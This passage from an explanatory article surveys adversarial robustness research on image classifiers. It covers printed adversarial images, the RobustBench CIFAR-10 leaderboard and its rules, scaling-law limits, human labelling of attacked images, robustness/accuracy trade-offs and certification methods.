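| Iterative least-likely class | 71.1 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 |

FGSM was the weakest attack on the digital files but the strongest on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the iterative methods' finer perturbations, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. Changes in brightness and contrast barely affected any of the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80–90% of the iterative methods' images from fooling the network. With a smaller ε, little effect remained after printing. At ε = 2/255, the network correctly classified 54.5% of the FGSM photographs, compared with 65.7% of the unaltered ones.

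Images that the network misclassified with high confidence as digital files did not always remain misclassified. When the researchers kept only images misclassified with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for FGSM but rose to 60.0% for the basic iterative method.

In these measurements, the attacker knew the network's weights. Kurakin and colleagues also showed some printed images to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app mislabelled them, including a picture of a washing machine. The images thus transferred both to another network and through a camera, but the demonstration used only a few images and gives no success rate.

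Plain attacks did worse in a later experiment with an iPhone 13 Pro. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printing destroyed FGSM and PGD perturbations at limits of 2/255 to 16/255, so the network classified the photographs correctly. When the attacks instead computed their loss from the network's predictions for printed and photographed images, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, but these perturbations worked poorly on the digital files.

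## How robust are the best MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers now?

The top CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, correctly labels 93.68% of test images without an attack and 73.71% when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% without an attack and 0% with one. The top classifier is much more robust than a version of the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues, which scores 44.04% under attack, but the attack still lowers its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. MNIST has no such leaderboard, and its nearly black-and-white pixels make high scores hard to interpret.

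### How RobustBench ranks classifiers

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the *RobustBench* site to separate real defences from those that only defeat the usual attacks. They run AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks, on each submitted network themselves, with the same perturbation limits for every network (8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10). Anyone may then try a stronger attack on a listed network. The site ranks networks by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached.

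The leaderboard generally excludes defences with any of these features:

- Gradients that are zero almost everywhere, as when a defence rounds its input.
- Randomness in the answer, so that the same image can get different labels on different runs.
- An optimisation loop that runs each time the network classifies an image.

No standard attack is reliable against such defences, so each one needs an attack designed for it. Croce and colleagues admit that the rule could bias the leaderboard and say they will relax it if a dependable standard test appears. For now, the rule excludes most diffusion-based purification because it is random.

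The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, shows why the ranking doesn't rely on AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse adds a step to an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. This raised the leading network's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA, which substitutes a smoother function when computing gradients, lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. Another network's score rose from 71.07% to 72.08% with MeanSparse, then fell to 68.94% under the BPDA attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model because that study uses only AutoAttack scores.

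AutoAttack seems much more dependable on plain adversarially trained networks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compares it with a long sequence of newer attacks on leading networks from 2023. The top network's accuracy was 71.00% under the sequence and 71.10% under AutoAttack. The difference was larger for a classifier that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one, with accuracies of 67.37% and 68.06%. All these figures are upper bounds, since an untried attack might reduce accuracy further.

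### Has anything overtaken the leader?

The leading network dates from 2024. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 was also from 2024. Two papers from 2026 report higher robust accuracy, but their results aren't comparable with the leading network's.

One is the network of coupled oscillators by Habibi and colleagues, which scores 76.63%. It starts in a random state for each image, so the leaderboard's rules would exclude it. The other is Wang's distance-based defence, which keeps the leading network's learned features and replaces its last step. The new step compares an image's features with a centre for each class. It computes these centres partly from the other images in the same batch, so an image's label can depend on those images.

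Wang reports that robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang acknowledges that the design obscures gradients, and therefore attacked it through two smoother substitutes and with the gradient-free Square Attack. These are serious tests, but MeanSparse also looked better than the original network until someone attacked it with the right method. The best-supported figure for robust accuracy at the end of 2026 is still 73.71%.

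### What raised the score?

Readers can use the leaderboard's list of models to compare networks that have the same design but different training. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a multiplier for the width of each layer.

| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
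| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

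Extra training images made the largest difference. The two networks from 2020 come from the same paper and have the same design, and the extra images raised robust accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and clean accuracy by 5.8. This fits the theoretical result that a classifier may need many more examples to resist perturbations than to label ordinary images.

Researchers then replaced the photographs with pictures from generative models. RobustBench does not count these as extra data, presumably because the generators learn from CIFAR-10 itself. Both the quality and the number of these pictures matter. On WideResNet-28-10, a better diffusion model raised the score from 63.38% in 2021 to 67.31% in 2023.

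Larger networks also helped, at least when they had enough data. With 100 million synthetic images, a small 18-layer network reached 58.50%, WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%. Without added images, going from WideResNet-34-20 to the somewhat larger WideResNet-70-16 gained only 0.3 points.

Better losses contributed less, though their effect is clear when the network stays the same. The first row of the table is TRADES, which adds two terms:

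loss on the clean image + β · (difference between the outputs for the clean and the attacked image)

The constant β controls how much clean accuracy the training can give up for stability. Adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method that also trains the network to withstand small changes to its own weights, reached 56.17% on the same design, 3.1 points more than TRADES. By 2023, a revised difference term gained only about 0.4 points on WideResNet-28-10.

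Two networks trained on single-step attacks, one by Wong and colleagues and one by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, are near the bottom of the list of 75 robust models, with robust accuracies of 43.21% and 43.93%. The best vision transformer on the list, XCiT-L12, has 57.58% robust accuracy and 91.73% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 16 points below the leader's, but the list has no transformer and convolutional network trained the same way on the same data, so it can't show which design is better.

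### How far can scale go?

The leading network came out of an attempt to find out whether more of everything would solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They repeated this with image generators of different quality, then fitted a formula to the resulting losses:

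L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures, and E rises as quality falls. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators that the researchers had left out of the fit.

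The fit shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. With good synthetic images, the best network size N grows as computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of images D grows as computation to the power 0.52. With 100 times the computation, the best network has about 9 times as many weights and trains on about 11 times as many images. Earlier record holders were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights with the same computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59%, about a point higher. A much larger training run produced the 73.71% network.

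The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off at around 90%, because E stays at about 0.5 even with unlimited perfect synthetic images. Getting near that limit would be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

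The details of an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude deserve little trust. This one also assumes that the type of network and the training method stay the same, while Bartoldson and colleagues themselves expect progress to come from more efficient algorithms. The curve alone would be weak evidence for a ceiling, so they also looked at the images that the best network misclassified.

### Some attacked images mislead people too

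Under AutoAttack, the record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all the attacked versions, marking each answer as low or high confidence, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4, a language model that can read images, also labelled the attacked versions.

On average, the people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they also got the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the same images, which gives 85.31% overall under the same assumption.

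Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like the wrong animal or vehicle. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

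An invalid image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because its true label has arguably changed. RobustBench uses 8/255 because no change of that size is supposed to alter the true label, but for about 7% of the test set, some changes apparently do. Leaving those images out raises the record network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points.

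The human figures are rough because the participants were three researchers who study adversarial examples, not typical viewers, and nobody labelled the 7,371 easier images. The attack also did not cause every mistake. Accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals, which implies that the participants mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the originals too. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the ones they labelled were among the harder ones.

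A perturbation made against an undefended network usually looks like noise, but one that fools a robust network has to add visible traces of another class. The attack on Galloway and colleagues' penalised model, for example, added a faint 3 to a 7. As classifiers improve, attacks with a fixed limit of 8/255 will more often produce images with no correct label.

### What does robustness cost in clean accuracy?

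Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that a classifier sometimes has to give up ordinary accuracy to gain robustness. Their argument uses an artificial problem with two classes, 1 and −1. Each example has one strong value, which equals the class, for example, 95% of the time and has the wrong sign otherwise. It also has many weak values, each mostly noise but leaning slightly towards the class.

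Suppose there are 1,600 weak values, with an average of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 160 or −160, with a standard deviation of 40, so its sign gives the right class more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.2 can shift the average of the weak values from 0.1 to −0.1, or the reverse, and the sum then gives the wrong class just as reliably. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong value, because that would take a shift of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong value is therefore right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

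No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data. One with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of examples. The strong value is wrong in 5% of examples, so the classifier must follow the weak values in at least four-fifths of those. After the attack, examples with a correct strong value look exactly like those examples, so the classifier follows the weak values, which are now wrong, at least four-fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

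The conflict arises because the attack makes the two classes look alike. If no allowed change could make one class look like another, a perfect classifier could be both accurate and robust. People come close to this on most CIFAR-10 images, so the trade-off in current networks may reflect poor training more than a fundamental limit. Pang and colleagues argued for this view in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022). They blamed the usual definition of robust error, which counts any change in the network's answer within the box as an error, even where the right answer should change. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found are examples of this.

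Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models then on the ℓ∞ leaderboard with that of ordinary classifiers. The robust models averaged 87.49%, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.50%. Much of that 12-point gap reflects the robust models' older or smaller designs, so Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a related design.

| Comparison | Average loss of clean accuracy (points) |
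|---|---|
| All 98 models, against the best ordinary classifier | 12.01 |
| 96 models, against the same or a related design | 7.59 |
| 41 models, against exactly the same design | 7.92 |
| Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary classifier | 5.85 |

The loss of clean accuracy that accompanies robustness has shrunk as robustness has risen, which would be unexpected under a strict trade-off. The TRADES network of 2019 had 84.92% clean accuracy, and the far more robust leader of 2024 has 93.68%. Robustness may still reduce clean accuracy, though. The leader was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures, and an ordinary network trained on the same pictures might also have improved. Bunzel had to estimate the ordinary accuracy of several large designs from smaller related designs, because nobody had published it.

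Combining two networks recovers some of the clean accuracy lost in making a classifier robust. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary network, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel reports that it has the smallest gap to the best ordinary classifier, at 4.27 points. However, that gap corresponds to a clean accuracy of 95.23%, which is the leaderboard figure for an earlier mixing method.

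### Why MNIST is a special case

On MNIST, researchers usually set ε to 0.3, almost ten times the CIFAR-10 limit. Mądry and colleagues reached 89.3% accuracy under attack there, which looks much better than anything on CIFAR-10, but Tramèr and colleagues found that an ordinary network does almost as well if every pixel is first rounded to black or white. Few of a digit's pixels start close enough to the threshold for an attack to push them across it, and the rounded image keeps nearly everything needed to recognize the digit.

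The same rounding defence fails on photographs. Suppose a photograph's values are spread evenly from 0 to 255 and the attacker may change each by up to 8. If the defender rounds every value to 0 or 255, only the 16 values nearest the threshold, or about 6%, can cross it. But using only two levels per colour channel removes most of the shading that distinguishes a cat from a dog. Keeping eight levels requires seven thresholds, and 44% of the values are then close enough to cross one. With 16 levels the share is 94%, and rounding offers hardly any protection.

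A high score on MNIST at ε = 0.3 may therefore show only that a network has learned to round pixel values. Croce and colleagues set up leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but not for MNIST. They note that researchers have tested new attacks so often on the same two published MNIST networks that some attacks may have become specialised to those networks.

### What can be proved?

Croce and colleagues note that finding a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for very simple networks, meaning that no efficient method is known. Methods that prove robustness therefore use approximations that never overstate robust accuracy but may understate it.

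Interval bound propagation is the simplest shortcut for ℓ∞ limits. Like the verifiers for few-pixel attacks, it tracks the range of values that each unit can take. For example, if pixels a and b are both 0.5 and ε is 0.1, an attack can change each to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, so a unit that computes 2a − b must lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

The method treats each unit's range as independent of the others. Suppose two units both compute a + b, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but each unit has a range from 0.8 to 1.2, so the method returns a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors grow over many layers until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Training the network on its worst-case scores keeps the ranges narrow but restricts what the network can learn.

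Randomized smoothing gives guarantees in ℓ2 and works with networks of any size. According to Talluri, Cohen and colleagues established it as a method of certification. The defender adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If the correct label wins with probability p, above one half, the vote cannot change for any perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

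σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, this is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, the limit on the ℓ2 leaderboard.

Smoothing is poorly suited to the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount gives a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, a guarantee out to that distance would require the classifier to label noisy copies correctly all but about two times in a trillion, which no realistic number of samples could confirm. With σ = 1, labelling 95.9% of the copies correctly would be enough, but the noise would have a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white, and little of the picture would survive.

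Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds on robustness out of the ranking because they are often far below the true robustness, especially for networks not trained to be provably robust. The leader's 73.71% is therefore its accuracy under the attacks tried so far, with no guarantee that stronger attacks won't lower it. Wong and colleagues could verify small MNIST networks exactly, but only at ε = 0.1. Proofs also depend on the software that produces them, and Talluri reports that a recent benchmark found bugs in three established verifiers.

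### Does robustness to one change cover others?

Robustness to one kind of attack mostly doesn't carry over to other kinds. In few-pixel tests, for example, CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness lost most of their accuracy when the attacker could change 20 pixels freely.

MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tests this more broadly. According to Talluri, it runs nine attacks at 20 strengths each against 16 defended models. Average performance across the attacks has improved with newer defences, but the models do worse than random guessing when each is scored by the attack that hurts it most. This result depends heavily on the strengths chosen, because a strong enough attack defeats any model. It is therefore better evidence of the gap between average and worst-case performance than of how the models would do against a realistic attacker. Talluri measured that gap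 at 23.5 percentage points in tests of leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms.

Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling changes that no attacker chose. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, which is a large change in ℓ∞ terms, unlike the small, precise perturbations used in training. Adversarial training still helps on average across all the corruptions in the same collection, such as noise and blur.
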